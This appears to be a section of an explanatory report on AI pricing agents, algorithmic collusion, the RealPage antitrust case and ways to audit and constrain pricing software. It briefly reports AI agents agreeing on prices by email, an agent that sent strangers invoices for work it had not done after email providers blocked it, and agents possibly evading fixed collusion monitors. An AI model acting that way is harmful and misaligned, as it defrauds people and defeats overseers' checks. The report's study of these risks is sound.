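For Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with a prompt much like the one in Vending-Bench. Anthropic reports that staff talked it into discounts and that it sold some items for less than it had paid, whereas a cartel would keep prices high. It also charged $3 for a soft drink that employees could get free from a nearby fridge.

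The simulations and Sonnet 3.7's real shop differ in too many ways to show whether agents are more generous in real life. Sonnet 3.7 is much older than the models that formed cartels, its customers were colleagues who enjoyed testing it, and it had no rival agent to email. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents choose the stock, suppliers and prices, but one agent or team runs all the machines at each site, so these shops don't test whether competing agents would fix prices either.

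Newer models have struggled to get real customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses in late November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and no human help. All 15 lost money, and together they made 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little. Three days is very short for a new business, but the test included the problem of finding customers, which a real business has to solve before its prices matter. Vending-Bench leaves this problem out, because a formula sends customers to the simulated machine every day.

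Those businesses had rules that required easy refunds and banned unsolicited messages. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier test with a much looser brief, in which seven agents each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Email providers blocked one agent, Qwen 3.8, for sending too many messages. It then sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done. These were real people, though the agent may have believed that it was in a test. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, and none of the agents earned any revenue.

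## Competitors that use the same pricing software

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites the economist Joseph Harrington's argument that competitors often use identical or very similar pricing algorithms because they share a supplier.

A supplier of pricing software to competing sellers can raise prices in three ways. It can use one seller's private data to recommend prices to another, design its software to suit customers who compete with each other, or give them all the same demand model, so they make the same mistakes. A ban on sharing data addresses only the first.

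### Private data makes price cuts visible

Suppose both drinks shops charge $6, and one quietly starts selling to its regulars for $5.20. The cut is more tempting when the other shop is less likely to notice. But if both shops' tills send every sale to the same software, the software can detect the cut and lower the other shop's price to match a week later.

Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, expects this kind of monitoring to be almost perfect. A seller could send its supplier false prices but would get worse recommendations back. The same data can also improve the demand model, which may lower some prices, so pooling data isn't always harmful.

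### When both sellers make the same mistake

Now suppose both shops charge the competitive price of $5.20 and sell 96 drinks each. They buy software that predicts sales correctly at $5.20, but assumes that a shop loses 24 drinks if it alone raises its price by a dollar. The true figure is 30. The software recommends $5.60 and predicts about 86 sales.

| Who follows the advice | Sales per shop following it | Profit |
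|---|---|---|
| Only one shop | 84 | $302 |
| Both shops | 88 | $317 |

At $5.20 each shop was earning $307. A shop that followed the advice alone would lose about $5 a week, and its owner might cancel the subscription. If both follow it, each gains about $10, and their sales are then so close to the prediction that a backtest would make the model look right. Prices have gone up even though the owners have made no agreement and the supplier has passed no data between them.

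A shared mistake can also lower prices. If the software assumed that each $1 increase in price would reduce sales by 40 drinks, it would recommend $4.80, and each shop would earn $291. But sellers are more likely to drop software that costs them money, so mistakes that raise prices probably last longer.

### Harrington's model of outsourced pricing

A shop that writes its own pricing software wants to make more money from drinks, while a software company wants to make more money from licences. Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, works out what difference this makes. In the model, two competing sellers each face demand of

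Q = a − bp + dr

where p is the seller's own price, r is its rival's, and a rises and falls with the strength of demand. Only the software can track a. The supplier chooses a pricing rule and a flat fee, and then each seller decides whether to buy. If its rival is buying, the most a seller will pay is

profit if both use the software − profit from declining it

When demand varies enough for both to buy, the supplier designs the rule to make this difference as large as possible.

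For the drinks shops, b is 30 and d is 10. Suppose half the weeks are quiet, with a at 160, and half are busy, with a at 240. This is a bigger swing than in earlier examples. A shop without the software can't tell which kind of week is coming, so it charges one price all year.

| What the software's prices maximise | Quiet week | Busy week | Average profit if both use it | Profit from declining | Most a shop would pay |
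|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each shop's own profit | $4.40 | $6.00 | $326.40 | $307.20 | $19.20 |
| The supplier's fee | $4.20 | $6.20 | $327.20 | $307.20 | $20.00 |
| The shops' joint profit | $5.00 | $7.00 | $340.00 | $333.33 | $6.67 |

The shops would earn most with the prices in the last row, but the supplier wouldn't. A shop that declined the software could charge $5.33, undercut its rival on average, and earn almost as much, so it would pay very little for a licence. The supplier does better if it keeps the average price at the competitive $5.20 and makes prices vary more. Its rule is

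p = 5.20 + (a − 200) / 40

whereas two shops that could track demand themselves would divide by 50. In general, the supplier's rule divides by 2(b − d), as a monopolist's would, and the competitive rule divides by 2b − d. A shop that sets its own price holds back in a busy week because it might lose customers to its rival. The supplier's rule doesn't hold back, because the rival's price is going up too.

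Customers are worse off even though the shops have no agreement and the average price is no higher. They save 20 cents a drink in quiet weeks but pay 20 cents more in busy weeks, when they buy more drinks. The difference between what customers would be willing to pay and what they actually pay shrinks by an average of $4.40 per shop per week. Each shop's profit rises by only 80 cents, and the software supplier can take that in its fee.

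The result changes if demand hardly varies. The supplier then sells the software to only one shop, and the software is useful because it commits that shop to a higher price. With no variation at all, that shop would charge $5.29 and the other would respond with $5.22, so both prices would rise by only a few cents.

Harrington assumes that the supplier charges a flat fee and that the software's prices can't depend on whether a customer's rival also subscribes. These assumptions rule out some worse outcomes. A supplier that took a share of its customers' profits would have a reason to recommend monopoly prices. If the software's prices could depend on who subscribed, it could charge $5 and $7 when both shops subscribed and compete hard when only one did. Declining the software would then be much less attractive.

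Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, also let sellers ignore the recommendations. The supplier gets them to comply by threatening to withdraw its service, but it still doesn't raise the average price. They disclose that a defendant in private litigation over this kind of software had retained Harrington, and that nobody connected with that litigation funded the study. Harrington (2025), in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, accepts that a supplier may sometimes have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level without its customers' knowledge, so the finding of no average markup shouldn't be treated as a general rule.

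These models imply a test for collusion. If subscribers have agreed to collude, their average price should rise as more of their competitors adopt the software; otherwise it should stay the same. The German petrol data would point to collusion under this test, since margins in small local markets rose only where every station had adopted. But separate algorithms that had learned tacit collusion could produce the same pattern, so the test can't prove an agreement by itself.

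### The RealPage case

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest supplier of rent-setting software for US apartment buildings. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, recommended rents to competing landlords using data from landlords' property management systems, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. In AI Revenue Management, one model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment, and two others predicted how likely current tenants were to renew. Together, these models did much the same job as the demand model in a pricing simulator. A third product, LRO, relied on data that landlords typed in themselves.

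The department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. It alleged that RealPage and the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data and to use the software to align their prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this software.

The Justice Department also alleged that the software's rules, called "guardrails", overrode its models in ways that tended to push rents up. The complaint, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), alleges that RealPage made its recommendations easier to accept than to decline, and pushed clients to accept them automatically. Multifamily Executive's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Alleged Algorithmic Pricing Scheme* lists phrases that the department attributed to RealPage, including "a rising tide raises all ships".

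RealPage replied that it helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions" and is "part of the solution" to the cost of housing, as quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. It settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a penalty, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025).

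The main terms are in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025):

| Subject | What RealPage has to do |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Stop using competing landlords' non-public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training its models | Use other landlords' data only if it is at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| Local detail | Estimate geographic effects no more finely than by state, and for some models only nationally |
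| Invented demand curves | Never use the same one for competing owners in the same metropolitan area |
| Limits on daily rent changes | Apply them equally to increases and decreases |
| Accepting recommendations | Let landlords refuse freely, and set their own limits for automatic acceptance |

A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend this by up to 18 months.

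The rule on invented curves comes closest to dealing with shared mistakes. RealPage could use such a curve for a building with too little history to fit its own. If two neighbouring buildings used the same curve, they would misjudge their tenants in the same way. But landlords can still share a model trained on old data from all of them, and they would then share any errors in that model.

Critics doubted that limits on data would be enough. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) asked the Justice Department to explain how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, quoted by Common Dreams, objected that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". Harrington's model partly supports the critics, because the supplier's rule raises prices in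 busy weeks without using a rival's private data. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the Justice Department presented LRO as a less restrictive alternative because it needed less non-public data, but the District of Columbia's attorney general argued that LRO's programming was anticompetitive too.

*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on 19 May that a federal judge had approved the settlement. North Carolina is still pursuing its own case, according to WSOC-TV. A group of states opposes RealPage's argument that the federal deal ended their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the District of Columbia's March 2027 trial date.

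Renters have also won nearly $360 million in settlements. A federal court in Tennessee approved them in a decision filed on 15 October, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Law360's *Renters Seek Final OK For $360M RealPage Antitrust Deals* says the settlements resolve claims against landlords.

Defendants also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so that sum isn't an estimate of how much the software raised rents. The best-known research on the question is a 2024 working paper by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim. Harrington and Ortner report that it found evidence of both anticompetitive and procompetitive effects. The software can have both because it can help a landlord fill empty apartments when demand is weak while also reducing competition between landlords.

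### Where the law draws the line

In the US, a violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, explains why tacit collusion is lawful even though it can harm customers as much as an explicit agreement. Similar prices don't prove a conspiracy, because sellers may each be reacting to the same market conditions. A court would also struggle to find a remedy without regulating prices itself or restricting their publication. Sethi argues that pricing algorithms could help courts get around both problems, but for now, if two drinks shops' separate agents learn to charge $6 without communicating, the high price alone is unlikely to break federal law. Agents that agreed on the price by email, as some did in Vending-Bench Arena, would look much more like an ordinary cartel.

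Sellers that share a supplier fall somewhere in between. Private plaintiffs often allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the supplier is the hub and the sellers are the spokes. They have to show that the sellers agreed with one another, even if each seller talked only to the supplier. For example, Harrington says it would help to show that the supplier told each seller that the software would produce prices above the competitive level, and made clear that it was telling the others the same. An agreement can be hard to prove, because sellers pay a pricing company to discuss prices with them. Handing over private data doesn't prove an agreement either, since a seller may want better recommendations whatever its rivals do. Judges have dismissed some of the hotel cases at an early stage but let the apartment cases proceed.

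In its case against RealPage, the Justice Department also relied on a simpler theory, that an agreement to share sensitive data can itself be unlawful. A simulator fitted to rivals' non-public data is therefore a legal risk even if nobody has agreed on a price. The settlement suggests that the department is less worried about training on old data than about setting prices with current data. But the settlement binds only RealPage, and the department says the right limits depend on the industry, so a company selling software to drinks shops can't assume that 12-month-old data is safe.

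Some states have gone further. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers any pricing tool that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. It bans using or distributing such a tool as part of a conspiracy, and bans coercing anyone into adopting the tool's prices. The definition includes public data, so it could cover a shared simulator fitted to rivals' posted prices, but probably not two agents that the shops built separately.

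New York's law, enacted in October 2025, applies only to rented housing. It bans landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses data from several landlords to coordinate between them. It mainly targets shared software rather than separate agents with no service in common. Another New York law requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

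European Union law also generally requires some form of coordination, so high prices that separate agents reach independently are not usually illegal. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors warn that putting confidential information into a shared pricing tool may count as exchanging it with rivals, so a simulator fitted to such data is risky in the EU too.

In a 2018 warning about market power, which Harrington quotes, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority said that an algorithm used across much of an industry could create "the ability and incentive to increase prices". *Algorithms*, a later paper on the UK government's website, points out that outside suppliers also make algorithmic pricing more accessible to small businesses, which can help them enter a market and compete.

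## Limiting what an agent can do with an unreliable simulator

The drinks shop's optimiser recommended $7.83 because the mistaken line, Q = 164 − 12p, made that price look best. Charging it would have lost the owner money without breaking any rule, so competition law wouldn't have protected her. Although some errors will remain in the simulator, she can limit how far the software acts on them.

### Price limits

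The simplest safeguard is to cap the price near the range already tested. The owner has charged $4 and $5, so she might set the cap at $5.50. The software would then choose $5.50 instead of $7.83. Its predicted weekly profit would fall from $408 to $343, but her actual profit would rise from $253 to $315.

The cap costs her little, because the best price, $6, would earn only $5 more. It would cost her $65 a week if customers were as insensitive to price as the mistaken line implies. She can't tell from her old records which case she is in, but she can find out by selling at $5.50. The line predicts 98 sales at that price, but she would actually average 90, and she could detect the gap in about 28 weeks. She could then correct the slope and decide whether to raise the cap.

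A limit on the size of each change is not a substitute for a fixed cap on the price. If the software can raise the price by 10% a week, it can get from $5 to $7.83 in five weeks, long before she has enough sales data to judge any of the increases. But a fixed cap needs revising when costs change. If the supplier doubled its price to $4, the best price would be $7, and a $5.50 cap would reduce weekly profit from $180 to $135.

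### Penalties for uncertainty

A cap treats $5.49 as safe and $5.51 as forbidden. A more gradual method is to lower a price's score as the evidence about it gets weaker. Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records without running new trials, often does this by fitting several models and penalising choices on which they disagree:

score = average predicted profit − λ × disagreement

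The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Virtual Taobao's penalty on large actions had a similar purpose.

The linear, constant-elasticity and logit models fitted the owner's coin-toss records equally well. The table shows how much their predictions disagree, measured as the gap between the highest and lowest predicted profit.

| Price | Average predicted profit | Disagreement | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 2 | True profit |
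|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $300 | $0 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| $6 | $328 | $24 | $316 | $280 | $320 |
| $7 | $330 | $80 | $290 | $170 | $300 |
| $9 | $268 | $294 | $121 | −$320 | $140 |

Without a penalty, software choosing among these prices picks $7. With λ = 0.5 it picks $6, the true best price, and with λ = 2 it stays at the current $5. The owner has to choose λ herself, and a very high value keeps the price where it is.

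The method fails when all the models share the same bias. When the same three models are fitted to her original records, from when she charged more in busy weeks, they predict 92, 95 and 92 sales at $6. These predictions differ by at most 3 drinks, but the true figure is 80. At $5 the models agree exactly, but all are 4 drinks too high. The penalty can protect her against a badly chosen curve or too few records, but not against confounding.

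### Prices that work under several assumptions

In robust pricing, the seller lists the markets it might be facing, works out the worst profit each price could bring, and picks the price with the best worst case:

max over prices p of min over markets m of profit in m at price p

The shop with a rival across the street has sales of Q = 200 − 30p + 10r, where p is the shop's price and r is the rival's. The owner doesn't know whether the rival will match her price or stay at $4.50.

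| Shop's price | Profit if the rival stays at $4.50 | Profit if the rival matches |
|---|---|---|
| $4.50 | $275 | $275 |
| $5.08 | $285 | $303 |
| $5.50 | $280 | $315 |
| $6.00 | $260 | $320 |

Charging about $5.08 guarantees her at least $285 whether or not the rival matches. Compared with charging $6, she earns $17 less if the rival matches and $25 more if it doesn't, so $6 is better on average only if the chance of a match is above 60%. If $5.08 seems too cautious, she can instead minimise the most she could fall short of the best available profit. At $5.50, she would fall short by about $5 whether or not the rival matches.

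These guarantees cover only the cases on her list. If the rival cut its price to $4, she would earn about $270 at $5.08. Adding cases gives her more protection, but usually lowers her profit in the more likely ones.

The same approach helps with the shop's uncertain slope. If the slope could be −12, −20 or −28, with 110 sales at $4.50 in each case, the robust price is $5.21, which would earn $289 in the worst case and $308 on the true line. This works even when all her fitted models share a bias, as long as she includes slopes that none of them produced.

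### Training and checking in more than one simulator

An agent that learns by trial and error can practise in many simulators with different slopes, costs and rivals. An error in only one of them then has little effect on its training. But training normally maximises the average score, which gives less protection than a robust choice. If the three slopes were equally common, the best fixed price on average would be $6. With the steepest slope, the shop would earn $272 at that price, slightly less than it earns at $4.50. An agent that sees its sales could learn to try a small price rise first and then adjust. But if every simulator is a variation on the mistaken line, the agent will still learn the mistake.

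The rivals should vary too. Luo and colleagues found that two Q-learning policies trained separately can earn less than competitive profits when they compete with learning switched off. An agent's behaviour towards one opponent also may not predict its behaviour towards another. Bichler and colleagues tested their single-price agent against a rule that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a period without one. From the third period, the agent matched the rule's price, so both kept selling and the rule kept raising its price. Both reached the maximum price in period 21 and stayed there. The same kind of agent had taken most of the profit from a rule that always undercut.

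Before release, the seller can score the agent's chosen price in a second simulator that the agent has never used. In the earlier example of ten equally good prices, the optimiser picked one that really earned $300, but the first simulator's estimate was $315. A second simulator with independent errors would estimate $300 on average, because the agent didn't choose the price for its score there. But if the seller scores 30 candidates in the second simulator and keeps the best, that price's score will be too high as well.

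The second simulator also needs better data than the first, or at least different data. If it were fitted to the owner's old records, $7.83 would pass the check again, while a line fitted to her coin-toss weeks would predict about 43 sales and a profit of $253 at that price. However, sales records reserved for the final check can't be used to improve the main simulator. The seller should also keep the second simulator's files where the agent can't read them.

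### Releasing prices in stages

In shadow running, the software recommends prices while people keep setting them. This is cheap and can reveal faults such as an order for 10,000 drinks, but it can't show whether a recommended price of $7.83 is a good one, because customers don't see that price.

The next stage is to charge the new prices in a few randomly chosen shops. Suppose a chain of 112 similar shops tries $5.50 in ten of them for four weeks. The mistaken line predicts 98 sales per shop per week. Average sales over the 40 shop-weeks have a standard error of about 2.4, so the chain might decide in advance to pause the software if the average is below 93. That rule would wrongly stop an accurate simulator about 2% of the time and would catch this mistaken one about 90% of the time.

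The chain can pause the software without reversing the price rise. The test shops would earn $315 each, compared with $300 at $5, so the rise would succeed even though the prediction was wrong. The chain therefore needs two stopping rules, one for withdrawing a price when profit falls and another for stopping further recommendations when predictions are wrong.

It should set both before the test starts, because a manager who keeps checking will eventually see a bad result by chance. With the usual 5% threshold, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. The rules should also stay in force for months after full release, since rivals may ignore price changes in ten shops but respond to them in 112.

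The chain should keep varying its prices slightly even then, so that it notices when demand changes. Randomly raising or lowering each shop's price by 25 cents would cost about $140 a week across the chain. After four weeks, the estimated slope would have a standard error of about 3. The timing of these changes should be independent of rivals' price changes, because sellers that happen to experiment together can end up with higher prices.

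### What a person approving a price needs to see

A person who approves price changes needs more than a margin preview. At $7.83, the preview would show the owner a margin of $5.83 a drink, nearly twice the $3 she makes at $5, which looks like a reason to say yes. The following information would be more useful:

| What to show | For the $7.83 recommendation |
|---|---|
| Prices with real sales data | $4 and $5 |
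| How the seller chose those prices | Higher in busy weeks, so confounding is likely |
| Predicted sales | 70 a week |
| Sales needed to match the profit at $5 | 52 a week |
| Profit if customers are more price-sensitive | $253 with a slope of −20, $97 with −28 |
| Assumed response from rivals | None, because the model leaves them out |
| Accuracy of earlier recommendations | No record yet |

The break-even figure is probably the most useful line, because the owner can judge it without understanding the model. She may well doubt that 52 people a week would pay $7.83 for a drink. A large retailer can't give every price change this much attention, but it could automatically approve small changes within the tested range and have people review the ones furthest outside it.

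### Auditing prices for collusion

Sellers have good reason to adopt the safeguards above, because fixing the simulator's error earns them more money. The owner makes $67 a week more at $6 than at $7.83. But if she and her rival both charge $6, a safeguard that returned them to the competitive price of $5.20 would cost each shop about $13 a week, to the benefit of customers. Few sellers are likely to adopt such a safeguard voluntarily, so regulators need a way to check prices from outside.

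Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed testing a seller's sales data rather than its code. Their test measures regret, the extra profit the seller could have made by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. In simplified form, the version they use, called calibrated regret, is

regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [profitₜ(σ(pₜ)) − profitₜ(pₜ)]

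Here T is the number of weeks, pₜ is the price in week t, and σ is any rule that swaps one price for another, such as "charge $5.33 whenever you charged $6". If both drinks shops charge $6 every week, that swap would raise one shop's weekly profit from $320 to $333, so its regret is about $13 a week. If both charge $5.20, no swap would raise profit and regret is zero. The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so a shop can't defend its $6 price by arguing that a cut would start a price war.

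A weaker test would compare the seller's profit only with the profit from the best single price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which two sellers pass this weaker test while charging high prices a substantial share of the time. One seller manipulates the other's learning algorithm, and both gain. At least one of them would fail a test based on calibrated regret.

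The auditor sees sales only at the prices the seller charged. The original proposal therefore required the software to have some chance of choosing each allowed price in every round. The refined version drops this requirement but assumes the worst about untried prices. Suppose the only allowed prices are $5.20 and $6, and two shops always charge $5.20, each selling 96 drinks a week. The auditor can't rule out that one of them would also sell 96 at $6 and make a profit of $384 instead of $307, so that shop fails the audit even though it is competing. If it charged $6 in occasional random weeks, the auditor would see that it sells only 72 drinks at that price, but each of those weeks would cost the shop about $19 in profit.

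Unknown costs are a harder problem, because the audit passes a seller whose prices make sense for at least one plausible unit cost. If a drink costs $2 but the auditor believes it could cost $3.33, two shops charging $6 look competitive. In simulations with Q-learning sellers, Hartline and colleagues found that the audit detected high prices when the auditor had a narrow, accurate range of costs, but missed them when the range extended far above the true cost. They suggest that regulators investigate costs separately, perhaps by requiring suppliers of pricing software to log the costs their customers enter.

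The audit also needs a lot of data. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a test that passes sellers with regret up to r and fails those above 2r. Apart from a slowly growing factor, the number of rounds it needs is proportional to

(k × highest price / (α × r))²

where k is the number of possible prices and α is the smallest chance of charging any one of them. Halving that chance quadruples the data required. A busy online market might supply enough, but a shop that sets one price a week could not.

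A failed audit isn't proof of collusion, because sellers that are bad at pricing fail too. A shop that followed its simulator to $7.83 would have high regret without colluding with anyone. Hartline and colleagues don't regard this as a serious problem, because good optimisation software is readily available.

A regulator that can query the software needs less information about the market. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) maps how frozen pricing policies respond, with an arrow from each combination of prices to the next. In tests on Q-learning, the collusion index was strongly correlated with the number of arrows leading directly into the prices where the market settles, and with how heavily the routes across the map depend on a single combination. Such a map would be much harder to make for a language-model agent, whose next price can depend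 on a long history and its own notes. A regulator can also read the agent's stated reasoning, but *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models' reasoning with their prices and found that this isn't enough by itself.

### Instructions, penalties and information

Telling agents not to collude is easy and can work. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 57% more than the competitive price of about $1.47. When instructed to avoid collusion, they charged about $1.04, which is 29% below the competitive price. Companies may have no incentive to add such an instruction, and regulators may be unable to verify it, according to the study. A company would have even less reason to keep an instruction that pushed its prices so far below the competitive level.

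The same model responded differently to a written ban in Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*. Their two firms choose how much of two products to make, and can collude by each specialising in one. On a collusion scale from 0 to 4, pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents went from 2.93 without a ban to 3.60 with one. The researchers also tested a system of penalties, with 90 runs per condition across six combinations of models:

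| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 44% |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% |

In the last condition, a program checked for signs of collusion, such as specialisation and high market concentration. It warned firms first, then fined them between 35% and 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend repeat offenders. The chance of a penalty multiplied by its size should at least equal the gain from colluding. If a drinks shop gains $13 a week from colluding and has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be at least $130.

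The program issued at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, so most firms didn't comply from the start. The researchers measured collusion by specialisation and concentration, which the program was already penalising. Agents could therefore have learned to avoid those signs while restricting competition in other ways, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds can lead to this.

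Garra (2026) tested a similar idea on prices in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and a prompt known to produce high prices. The paper's collusion index is based on prices, not profits.

| Intervention | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
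| Damages deducted from profit | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| An additional seller with random prices | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The damages grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. Agents saw only their reduced profits, and Garra found no clear evidence that they noticed a regulator. A real regulator would have trouble copying this scheme, because it would first have to estimate the competitive and monopoly prices used in the formula. The additional seller had the largest effect, but a real seller would have to make enough money to stay in business. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only seven runs per condition and one model. Under a second prompt that already led to low prices, the warning slightly raised the index, from −0.17 to −0.04.

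The timing of penalties may also matter. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), an unexplained penalty had no significant effect once collusion had formed, though the agents in that study checked each other's work rather than setting prices.

Another option is to change what agents can see, but this doesn't reliably lower prices. In Bichler and colleagues' tests of identical agents, hiding rivals' prices or summarising the price history lowered prices, but only shortening the history didn't. In other tests, just one of the two agents had a summarised history. The market price averaged 0.28 when that agent could see its rival's price and 0.25 when it couldn't. Both figures, from one run each, are far above the top of the competitive range, about 0.126. Bichler and colleagues recommend certification tests that vary an agent's opponents, what it sees, how much it remembers and how often it updates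 its prices. A regulator that tested an agent in only one setup could approve software that keeps prices high in another.
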